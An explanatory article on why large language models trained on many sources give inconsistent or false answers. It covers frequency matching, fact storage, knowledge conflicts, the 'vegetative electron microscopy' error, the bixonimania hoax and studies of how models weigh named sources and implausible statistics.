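# Knowledge integration failures in large models trained on many sources

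## How one model learns from many sources

Knowledge integration failures are errors caused by how a machine-learning model combines material from many sources. A source is any document, website, dataset or institution that supplies data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from millions of web pages, books, news articles, scientific papers and forum posts. Some of these texts are out of date, some are wrong, a few are jokes, and many use one name for several different people. Developers train a single model on all of them, and its output may contradict itself, merge facts about unrelated things, or present a falsehood as certain. Image models have similar problems when their training images come from many institutions.

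### Training on the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of adjustable numbers. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for each possible next token.

Training sets the model's weights. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe a procedure in which the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Nobody has to write the answers, because the right answer at each position is the word that occurs there. Developers call this stage pretraining and usually follow it with shorter rounds of further training, called fine-tuning.

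"Right" in that description means only that the prediction matches the text. A sentence that names the wrong capital of a country is therefore as good a training target as one that names the correct capital.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. At each position the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurs. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The loss is the average of these penalties over the whole text. Because the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, confident mistakes receive very large penalties, which matters a great deal when sources disagree.

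### Seventy documents against thirty

Suppose that a training corpus contains 100 documents about an invented painter, Anna Weir. Seventy give her birthplace as Leeds and thirty give it as Hull. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the text before the town's name is identical in all of them, and that each town is a single token. If the model puts probability p on Leeds and the rest on Hull, its average loss at that position is

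L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which equals zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. A model that puts 99% on Leeds, the better-supported answer, has a loss of 1.39, about twice that of the even split, because its loss on the thirty Hull documents is so high.

With any number of competing answers, cross-entropy is likewise lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the answers' actual proportions in the training data. Predicting answers in these proportions is known as frequency matching. The formula does not depend on where Weir was actually born, so the best value of p would still be 0.7 if she came from Hull.

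Frequency matching is only a tendency, because the calculation assumes a model with enough capacity and training to reach the minimum, and a corpus in which nothing else helps to predict which town a given document will name. Real models may depart from it, so *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses it as the neutral baseline for measuring any preference for correct answers.

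The answer a user sees also depends on how the program chooses a token from the probabilities, so the same weights can appear to give consistent or inconsistent answers. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so every user would get Leeds and none would see the disagreement. Under ordinary sampling, the program draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about three answers in ten would be Hull. Lowering a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, Leeds would come up about 84% of the time.

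Now suppose the documents no longer share the same wording. The seventy Leeds documents all contain "The birthplace of Anna Weir is", and the thirty Hull documents all contain "Anna Weir hails from". The lowest-loss prediction depends on the context. Every document that contains "Anna Weir hails from" continues with Hull, so the best prediction after those words is Hull with near certainty, even though Hull is the minority answer overall. A question that resembles only the Hull documents can therefore lead the model to answer Hull without mentioning Leeds.

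The division is seldom so clean. With some overlap between the groups, the arithmetic might run as follows.

| Wording before the town | Leeds documents | Hull documents | Lowest-loss probability of Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The birthplace of Anna Weir is" | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| "Anna Weir hails from" | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| Both wordings pooled | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Findings are mixed on how far real models pool evidence across wordings. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on invented biographies in which newspaper-style and novel-style texts gave conflicting details. The model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of plain test statements. When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the figure was 64.8%, so imitating the novel style did not bring out the answers given in the novel-style texts. Changing the form of the question,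 for instance from open to multiple choice, seems to make much more difference, for reasons related to how models store facts.

### Text without labels

A human reader who saw both birthplaces would want to know who reported each one, and when. In ordinary pretraining, documents arrive as plain text with no separate field for author, date or reliability. The model can learn about provenance only from cues in the text itself, such as a byline, a dateline, a phrase like "according to the ministry", the spelling or the tone. A parody that copies the format of a news report contains most of the same cues as a real one.

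Losing the label can make compatible facts appear to contradict each other. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of the question "When does the school year start?" A model will answer September, although the answer depends on the country. The model may well have learned the dates for many countries without learning which date belongs to which country.

To restore some of the missing information, the researchers pretrained pairs of models on identical news articles, but for one model in each pair they added the web address, country and continent to the top of every article. They then asked questions whose answers differ between two countries, naming the country in each prompt, and recorded how often the model's preference shifted in the right direction for both countries. For models with 3 billion weights, the labels raised this rate from 21.36% to 24.13%, so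 even the labelled model failed about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also measured accuracy for each country separately. On that measure, the labelled model scored 9.2 percentage points higher than a model with no labels in training and no country named in the prompt, so this larger gap reflects both the training labels and the naming of the country.

A document's source label also doesn't indicate whether the document is trustworthy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested adding web domains such as en.wikipedia.org to training documents, and found that short machine-written topic labels, such as "gaming forum", worked about as well. It tentatively suggests that labels help by grouping similar documents together. The model might learn which of these groups are useful, but the labels don't include that information.

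### How facts come to be stored

The loss determines which predictions are best, but not how a network comes to produce them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied that process in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a setting simple enough to measure. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. A typical sentence is "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." They varied the phrasing and tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentence patterns that had not been used for that person in training, so a good score required knowing the fact, not just remembering a sentence.

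Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was in the population. At this point it would predict Shanghai as a birthplace at the rate Shanghai occurred among all birthplaces, regardless of who the person was. Performance then stayed flat for a long period, nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to connect particular names with particular attributes only after this plateau.

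The plateau turned out to hide some construction work. In the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier research, recalling a fact takes several steps:

- An early attention layer, a component that moves information between positions in the text, gathers the pieces of the name together.
- Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, work rather like a lookup table: the name goes in and stored information about the person comes out.
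- A late attention layer selects the attribute that the sentence calls for.

Until the attention parts are in place, the error signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name, and the lookup table fills very slowly. The researchers tested this by restarting training from scratch with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new run had no plateau.

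When a few people appeared in the data far more often than the rest, the model left the plateau sooner but took longer to learn the people who appeared rarely. In natural text, too, a few celebrities appear often and many other people appear only once or twice.

As soon as the model acquired knowledge of individuals, it also began to give overconfident, wrong attributes to people it had never encountered, instead of using the population averages it had learned at the start. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data. Fine-tuning the model on new people made its performance on the original people collapse within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a tiny network without attention behaved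 in much the same way, so the damage most likely lies in the lookup table, where new entries corrupt old ones because they share the same weights.

These models were small, and every imaginary person had one consistent set of attributes, so the experiment shows how facts are learned and overwritten, but not how contradictory facts compete. Pretraining on less artificial data also looks messier. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over successive stretches of training and found that models keep both learning and forgetting them, and that a fact's frequency alone does not determine which happens.

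A model does not necessarily store each fact in one place. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, in six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model stored each fact in one place, it should be able to produce a fact it knew in one format in every other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the testable combinations of fact and format, the fact did not appear as expected.

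They also looked inside several models for components tied to one fact in one format. In a typical case, switching those components off cut accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. This makes the Weir example more worrying, because if a model answers open questions and multiple-choice questions from partly separate stores, correcting one store may leave the other unchanged.

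### Belief, retrieval and conflict

Here a "belief" is a claim that a model asserts or relies on across differently worded questions. The word describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. A model that answers Leeds to one wording and Hull to another has no belief about Weir's birthplace, however confident each answer sounds. Beliefs are still common. *KScope* (2025) found that models working from memory alone more often gave consistent answers, whether right or wrong, than conflicting ones.

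Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from memory alone, using its weights with no document in the prompt. Many products add retrieval, in which the software fetches documents, for example through a web search, and places them in the prompt before the model answers. This leaves the weights unchanged. Retrieval often helps, and KScope recorded more consistently correct answers on every dataset when the prompt contained supporting text. But it also creates new opportunities for sources to disagree.

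*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these disagreements, which it calls knowledge conflicts, by where the contradictory information is found. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights, perhaps because the world has changed since training or because someone has planted misinformation. In an inter-context conflict, two passages in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search returns an old article and its correction. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights themselves hold contradictory information, and the model gives different answers when the same question is rephrased. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this scheme for disagreements between an AI agent's stored memories and its written instructions.

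Context-memory conflicts are the easiest to set up, and researchers have studied them most. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false statements such as "The capital of France is London" before a question about the same fact, and phrased each statement in 19 ways. Models accepted the false statement more often than average when it was phrased as a command ("Remember that...") or appealed to an authority, and less often when it was phrased as someone else's opinion ("My brother believes..."). In two of the three model families, larger models relied more on their parametric knowledge.

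Whether a passage overrides what a model has learned also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares facts that never change with facts that vary over time or with a person's viewpoint. A doctored passage was better at overturning fixed facts than facts that change regularly, even though a new document should matter most for facts that change.

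Researchers have studied conflicts inside the weights far less. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies. Xu and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to inconsistent training data and say that random sampling makes the effect worse. They also describe a 2023 test in which GPT-4, then a leading model, answered reworded commonsense questions inconsistently 13% of the time.

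### Four kinds of failure

Knowing where a conflict sits does not tell us what went wrong in learning, and some failures involve no conflict at all. A corpus can be unanimous and false. It can also contain two true statements that no document ever puts side by side, in which case the loss gives the model little reason to connect them. It helps to separate four kinds of failure:

- Misleading data accepted: a model comes to assert a false claim after further training on documents that take the claim for granted, which according to *Believe It or Not* (2025) typically requires 2,000 to 10,000 of them.
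- Data wrongly combined: a model describes one chemist's career and adds the patents of another chemist with the same name.
- Incompatible data left unresolved: a model places Anna Weir's birth in Leeds or in Hull, depending on how the user asks.
- Compatible data never joined: training on "A robin is a bird" does not make a model any likelier to predict "Robins can fly", according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), although models can draw that inference when the premise is in the prompt.

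## A scanning error that became a scientific term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in published scientific papers and in the output of several large language models. Electron microscopy is a real technique that uses a beam of electrons to image very small structures, but it has no "vegetative" form. Biologists call a bacterial cell vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore. Nobody seems to have planted the phrase as a hoax.

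### Two explanations for one phrase

In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus pointed out the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist commented on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates scientific fraud. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, from February 2025, Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more articles, most with authors from Iran.

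Magazinov suggested that the phrase began with a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes the same kind of fault in the digitised text of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

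Readers commenting under the Retraction Watch article offered another explanation. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so one wrong dot could turn "scanning electron microscopy", a standard laboratory technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy" when someone translated the text into English. This would explain why so many of the papers have Iranian authors. It also fits a correction by the Swiss publisher MDPI, which changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in one article.

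Snoswell and colleagues think both errors happened. They attribute the phrase's first appearance to the scans, and its use in two papers from 2017 and 2019 to translation. Both papers predate GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model in their tests, so GPT-3 can't be the source of the phrase in those papers, though translation software might be.

### How journals handled it

In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues found 22 papers on Google Scholar that contained the phrase. Investigators of scientific fraud treat it as a "fingerprint", an odd wording that suggests a paper mill was involved. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers or authorship on them. The wastewater paper matched a Persian-language advertisement for authorship on Telegram. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other concerns.

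Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which had appeared in a February 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief was "content" with the wording because it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper had used the supposed technique on cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, and Magazinov ridiculed the idea that this cellulose was a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

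The publication of the phrase matters more for a model's training than the defence of it. Journal articles have the formal style and scholarly apparatus that usually go with reliable text, and nothing in the wording of these papers marked the phrase as a mistake.

### Dating the error with old models

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the 1950s papers and checked how each one continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

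The researchers then compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that the "most likely vector" was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation maintains. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive now holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by another 3 to 5 billion every month. Witzenberger explained in Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that the older models did not produce the phrase and GPT-3 did, so it must have entered at around that time.

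The test is good evidence that GPT-3's training text contained the phrase. A model that had learned only ordinary scientific English would be unlikely to make exactly this mistake. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size as well as data. It had over a hundred times as many weights, and larger models generally retain more rare text. GPT-2's training text might also have contained the phrase without GPT-2 learning it.

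The test also does not identify which pages the model learned the phrase from. The faulty scans are an obvious candidate because the prompts came from the 1950s papers, but the 2017 and 2019 papers were also available before GPT-3's release. A model that had learned the phrase from one of their abstracts might complete a snippet about vegetative cells in the same way.

It is also unclear how much language models contributed to the phrase's appearance in the later papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were using chatbots, but paper mills copying from one another or repeating the same translation error could produce a similar rise. The test shows that a model will write the phrase when continuing an old article on bacteria. The published results don't cover whether the same model would write it unprompted in a paper about wastewater.

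*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the conclusions researchers can draw from a model depend on how much they know about it. In this case, Freethink reports, the team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI had mentioned it in its GPT-3 paper.

### Why a few copies are enough

Frequency matching explains how such a rare phrase can survive. It depends on an answer's share of the relevant documents, however few there are, and a nonsense phrase has few competing answers. Before 2022, people had little reason to write that vegetative electron microscopy does not exist, because almost nobody had heard of it.

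Suppose that a corpus contains ten passages with "vegetative electron microscopy" and a million with "scanning electron microscopy", and ignore every other kind of microscopy. The best prediction depends on how much of the phrase is already in the context:

| Text so far | What competes | Lowest-loss prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "We examined the samples by" | A million passages with "scanning" | "vegetative": 0.001% |
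| "We examined the samples by vegetative electron" | Nothing | "microscopy": 100% |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy is" | Nothing that denies it exists | Whatever the ten passages say |

In the first row the phrase is very rare, so a model would rarely produce it unprompted. In the other two rows, ten passages determine the whole answer. If a user asks what vegetative electron microscopy is, the question supplies the rare words, and all the directly relevant training text treats the technique as real. Snippets from the 1950s papers probably have a similar effect, since they closely resemble the faulty scans and very little else.

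This holds only if the model learns the passages. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn rare facts slowly, so ten passages among trillions of tokens may have no lasting effect. The model is more likely to learn them if the training data contains repeated copies of the pages they appear on.

Direct evidence for the effect of unopposed errors comes from a much smaller setting. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 100 examples containing factual errors and 900 clean ones drawn at random from a general set of instructions and answers. The models repeated the errors when they answered related questions. Most of the clean examples presumably had nothing to do with those facts, so they could not counteract the errors. However, one example in ten contained errors, a far higher proportion than any phrase of this kind reaches in a web corpus.

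### Why removal is hard

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. Models reinforce the error when people publish text that a model wrote, crawlers collect it, and developers train the next model on it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that when a later model learns an earlier model's factual errors as truth, those errors become entrenched and harder to correct.

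Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every document that contains the phrase would also remove legitimate references to it, including their own article. Those references are the only documents from which a model could learn that the phrase is nonsense. A perfect filter would leave the next model with no information about the phrase, so a user who asked might get a plausible definition made up from the separate meanings of "vegetative" and "electron microscopy". An imperfect filter could be worse, because it might remove the corrections but miss some errors where the phrase is misspelled or split by a line break.

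General quality filters have a different weakness because they judge text by how it looks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million documents in part of FineWeb, a cleaned-up corpus made from Common Crawl, for pages of random text generated by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers. It found one such page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with a confidence of 0.985. The filtering removed most of these pages, and the researchers estimate that about 3% get through. But a scanned journal article with two columns run together looks much more like normal prose than random text does, and all its words are spelled correctly.

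Searching by hand or by sample doesn't help much with a phrase this rare. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that an earlier study of Common Crawl examined only 1% of its files because of hardware limits. If a phrase occurs in twenty documents scattered at random, a 1% sample will miss all of them about 82% of the time.

News coverage since 2025 may have done more than any filter to correct the error. It has put many corrections online, so newer models may well describe the phrase as an error when a user asks about it. The same models could still complete a snippet of the 1950s papers with the nonsense phrase, because the corrections mostly appear in different contexts. The output would then depend on the prompt, as it did with the two wordings about Weir's birthplace. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both date from 2024, and there appears to be no published test of the phrase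 on models from 2026. A useful test would include both direct questions about the phrase and snippets to complete.

### Tracing an output to its training text

When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can look for an error's source directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It compares a model's answer with the full training data, which for one OLMo 2 model amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The process has five steps:

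1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and that cannot be made longer without losing the match.
2. Keep the stretches with the least common words. An answer of 450 tokens would keep 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each one.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.

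This takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the software uses an index called a suffix array. The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the search range. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) provides an open-source version of the matching procedure that processes outputs in batches.

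This method works well for a fixed, unusual phrase. If an OLMo model wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", the tool could show whether the matching documents were faulty scans, Iranian papers or news reports, and often give their web addresses. That would address the question the GPT-3 test left open, but only for OLMo.

Exact matching is less useful when the words are common. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked an OLMo model about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from exposure to other people's trauma. OLMoTrace matched the answer's list of symptoms to a document about nicotine and caffeine. Their own system searches the same data for related terms as well as exact ones, and the documents it found were generally more relevant. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*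 (2026) found that renaming the variables was enough to make OLMoTrace lose the true source of longer code excerpts.

Liu and colleagues caution that even a perfect match does not prove that a document caused the output. Methods that estimate each training example's influence from the model's internal workings come closer to showing cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes one that picked out the erroneous examples with nearly perfect precision, but it searched only 1,000 examples. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, an older method of this type, too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

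Only the developer of a closed model could run the same search on its training data. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes two sources: the model's outputs and its published tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects which character sequences were common in the data used to build it, so it is unlikely to reveal anything about a phrase that occurs a few dozen times. Ruckdeschel and colleagues know of only one publicly searchable index of a training corpus on this scale, the one for OLMo 2.

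Common Crawl is public, so anyone with enough computing power could search it for the phrase. But developers filter the crawl before they train on it, so finding a page there does not show that GPT-3 learned from it.

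## An invented eye disease that chatbots reported as real

Bixonimania is a fictitious skin condition. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team in 2024 and put documents about it online to see whether chatbots would repeat them as medical fact. It supposedly comes from the blue light of screens and causes sore eyes and pink eyelids. Because the false documents were deliberate and most have exact dates, researchers can compare a chatbot's answer with what was online when it gave that answer, which nobody could do for "vegetative electron microscopy".

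### What the team published

The name first appeared on 16 March 2024, in a post on the blogging website Medium. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast, Osmanovic Thunström told Rachel Feltman that she had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could follow from start to finish. She knew that developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, the web archive that probably supplied GPT-3 with its nonsense phrase. She gave the disease an invented researcher at an invented university, because she expected universities to rank highly as sources, and mentioned it in several places online. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* counts only two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

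Both preprints appeared on Preprints.org, a server owned by the publisher MDPI. Their lead author is "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic", roughly "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes software that detects the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, then calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and describes a trial of blue-light lamps on "Fifty made-up individuals". Both name the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, after a villain in *The Simpsons*, as their funder, and the April preprint thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

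Other signs require some background knowledge. The "-mania" ending is used in psychiatry, not eye medicine. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The May preprint reports the strongest reaction in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the real Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI. The preprint also contradicts itself, since its abstract divides fifty participants between two groups and a table lists fifty in each. The same table shows the exposed group already had much pinker eyelids at the start, which random assignment should have prevented.

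Neither abstract contains any of the plain admissions, which are all in the body text. This matters because search tools often pass a model short excerpts instead of whole papers. A model that received only the April abstract would have read about a rare disorder affecting roughly 1 in 90,000 people, and the only clear clue in the text would have been the odd wavelength.

### What the chatbots answered, and when

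Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" on 13 April 2024, four weeks after the first blog post and two days before the team submitted the April preprint. The date comes from *Bixonimania* (2026), a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, writes that chatbots began reporting the disease as real within weeks of the team uploading the two studies, but Copilot did so before either study was public. It had therefore not seen the studies' joke about Starfleet Academy and was most likely working from the blog posts.

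Four weeks is also too short for the blog posts to have reached Copilot through training. A developer has to collect pages, filter them, train a model on them, test it and release it, which normally takes many months. A search engine can index a new page within days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so it is far more likely to have retrieved the posts through search.

The same reasoning applies to Perplexity, an AI search engine. On 27 April it gave the disease's prevalence as one in 90,000, the figure in the abstract that had gone online the day before. The team may have used the number earlier in a blog post, but even the first post was only six weeks old by then.

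Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also answered questions about bixonimania in April 2024. Gemini blamed excessive exposure to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. A third possible explanation is that when a user names bixonimania and describes some symptoms, a model whose training data did not include the word may build a plausible answer from the question. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained similarly assigned attributes with confidence to people who were not in their training data.

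Details that the user did not supply are therefore the best evidence that a document was involved. Examples are the prevalence figure and, when the user has described only symptoms, the name "bixonimania". Smithsonian magazine reports that some answers came from direct questions about bixonimania and others from questions about eyelid colouring and blue light. In one such conversation, which Osmanovic Thunström described to Feltman, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then asked about screens when she ruled those out. It then suggested other kinds of hyperpigmentation, and bixonimania only at the end.

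| Answer | Already online | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 13 April 2024 | Blog posts | Retrieval |
| Perplexity, 27 April 2024 | Blog posts, April preprint | Retrieval |
| Gemini and ChatGPT, April 2024 | Blog posts, perhaps the April preprint | Retrieval, or elaboration of the question |
| ChatGPT, March 2026 | Both preprints and a journal article citing one of them | Retrieval or the weights |

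Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of the models, and she was surprised at how quickly the chatbots picked up even the blog posts. She explained the result mainly in terms of training data, though she also mentioned that chatbots take in live information from the internet. The quick uptake is a reason to doubt the training explanation, at least for 2024. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots with web search will repeat a handful of fake pages, but much weaker evidence that those pages ever changed a model's weights.

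Testing the chatbots with web search switched off would have shown whether they were relying on search results or parametric knowledge. A chatbot that still gave the prevalence figure, or named the disease when given only the symptoms, would have to be using parametric knowledge. The Star, Smithsonian magazine and Futurism did not report whether search was on for each answer.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

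The disease entered the peer-reviewed literature on 27 November 2024, in the journal *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. One sentence in the article describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, reports that further research on its mechanism is under way, and cites the May preprint. It comes just after a passage on screen use, which the study had found to be higher in patients with more severe dark circles, a result that fitted well with a disease supposedly caused by blue light.

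Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to language models, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but she did not describe comparing the same chatbot's answers before and after November 2024, which would be needed to show it. The citation does show that a check run by people missed the fabrication, as the chatbots did, although anyone who had read the preprint's methods section would have come across the made-up participants.

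*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after an enquiry from the journal *Nature*. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* published its report on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the May preprint, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the April preprint.

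The journal article was up for 16 months before it got a retraction notice, and the May preprint for 23 months before it got a withdrawal notice. A web crawl from 2025 would therefore contain both as ordinary scientific papers, and the later notices don't change copies that developers have already stored.

### Who said it, and how often

In April 2024 the only pages about bixonimania treated it as real, so chatbots had little conflicting information to use. Now a search can return news reports of the hoax alongside old copies of the papers. Xu and colleagues call this an inter-context conflict, and the model's answer depends on which documents it relies on.

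In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how a document's named source affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of tables from descriptions of fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, so the models had learned nothing about them in training. The two tables in each pair differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. They then asked the models which detail was right, presenting every pair in both orders because models often favour one position.

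To isolate the effect of the source, they compared the model's choice with its choice when the same tables had no source at all:

preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives detail A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 0.15.

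All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". Averaged across models, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. Within a type, models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

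A preference for official records is often sensible, but the agencies in this experiment were invented, and their names alone were enough to trigger the preference. An invented university would presumably benefit from the same weakness, though the researchers did not test universities.

Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. This is a problem for a chatbot with web search, because several pages may trace back to one author. Two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article look like five sources on bixonimania, but all of them depend on the same team's invention. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with a fine-tuning method that kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

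Models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when a version of the test offered it as a third option. Three OLMo models gave it an average probability of 1.3% or less. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave it 59.4% when the tables had no sources, but only 45.8% when they did. The prompts gave no way to tell which detail was true, so naming two unknown sources should not have made the model more likely to pick one.

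### Impossible statistics

Names and repetition are surface cues, but a careful reader can also check a document's content, for instance by noticing that a trial described as having fifty people lists a hundred in its table. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check statistics this way. Their June 2026 study covers three Claude models from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open models, one each from the Qwen and OLMo families.

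Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity: a company's customer retention, the return on its advertising or the prevalence of a disease. In the central test, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how it supported its figure. It gave either no support, a plausible method (alone, with valid statistics or with impossible ones), or technical jargon from the wrong field.

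One of the impossible statistics was a 95% confidence interval, a range that is meant to allow for sampling error, running from 74.97% to 75.03% for a study of 2,400 customers. The usual formula shows why no such study could produce it. For a proportion p in a sample of n people, the margin on each side is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) = 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, which is nearly 60 times as wide.

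The researchers measured how far the dissenter pulled the model's own estimate away from the others:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

A weight of 0 means the dissenter had no effect on the model's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the estimate matched the dissenter's figure. In one conversation, the other sources averaged about 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%, with an interval just as implausible as the one above. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included a note that the interval was suspicious, but its final estimate was 52% to 55%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.82 and 0.91.

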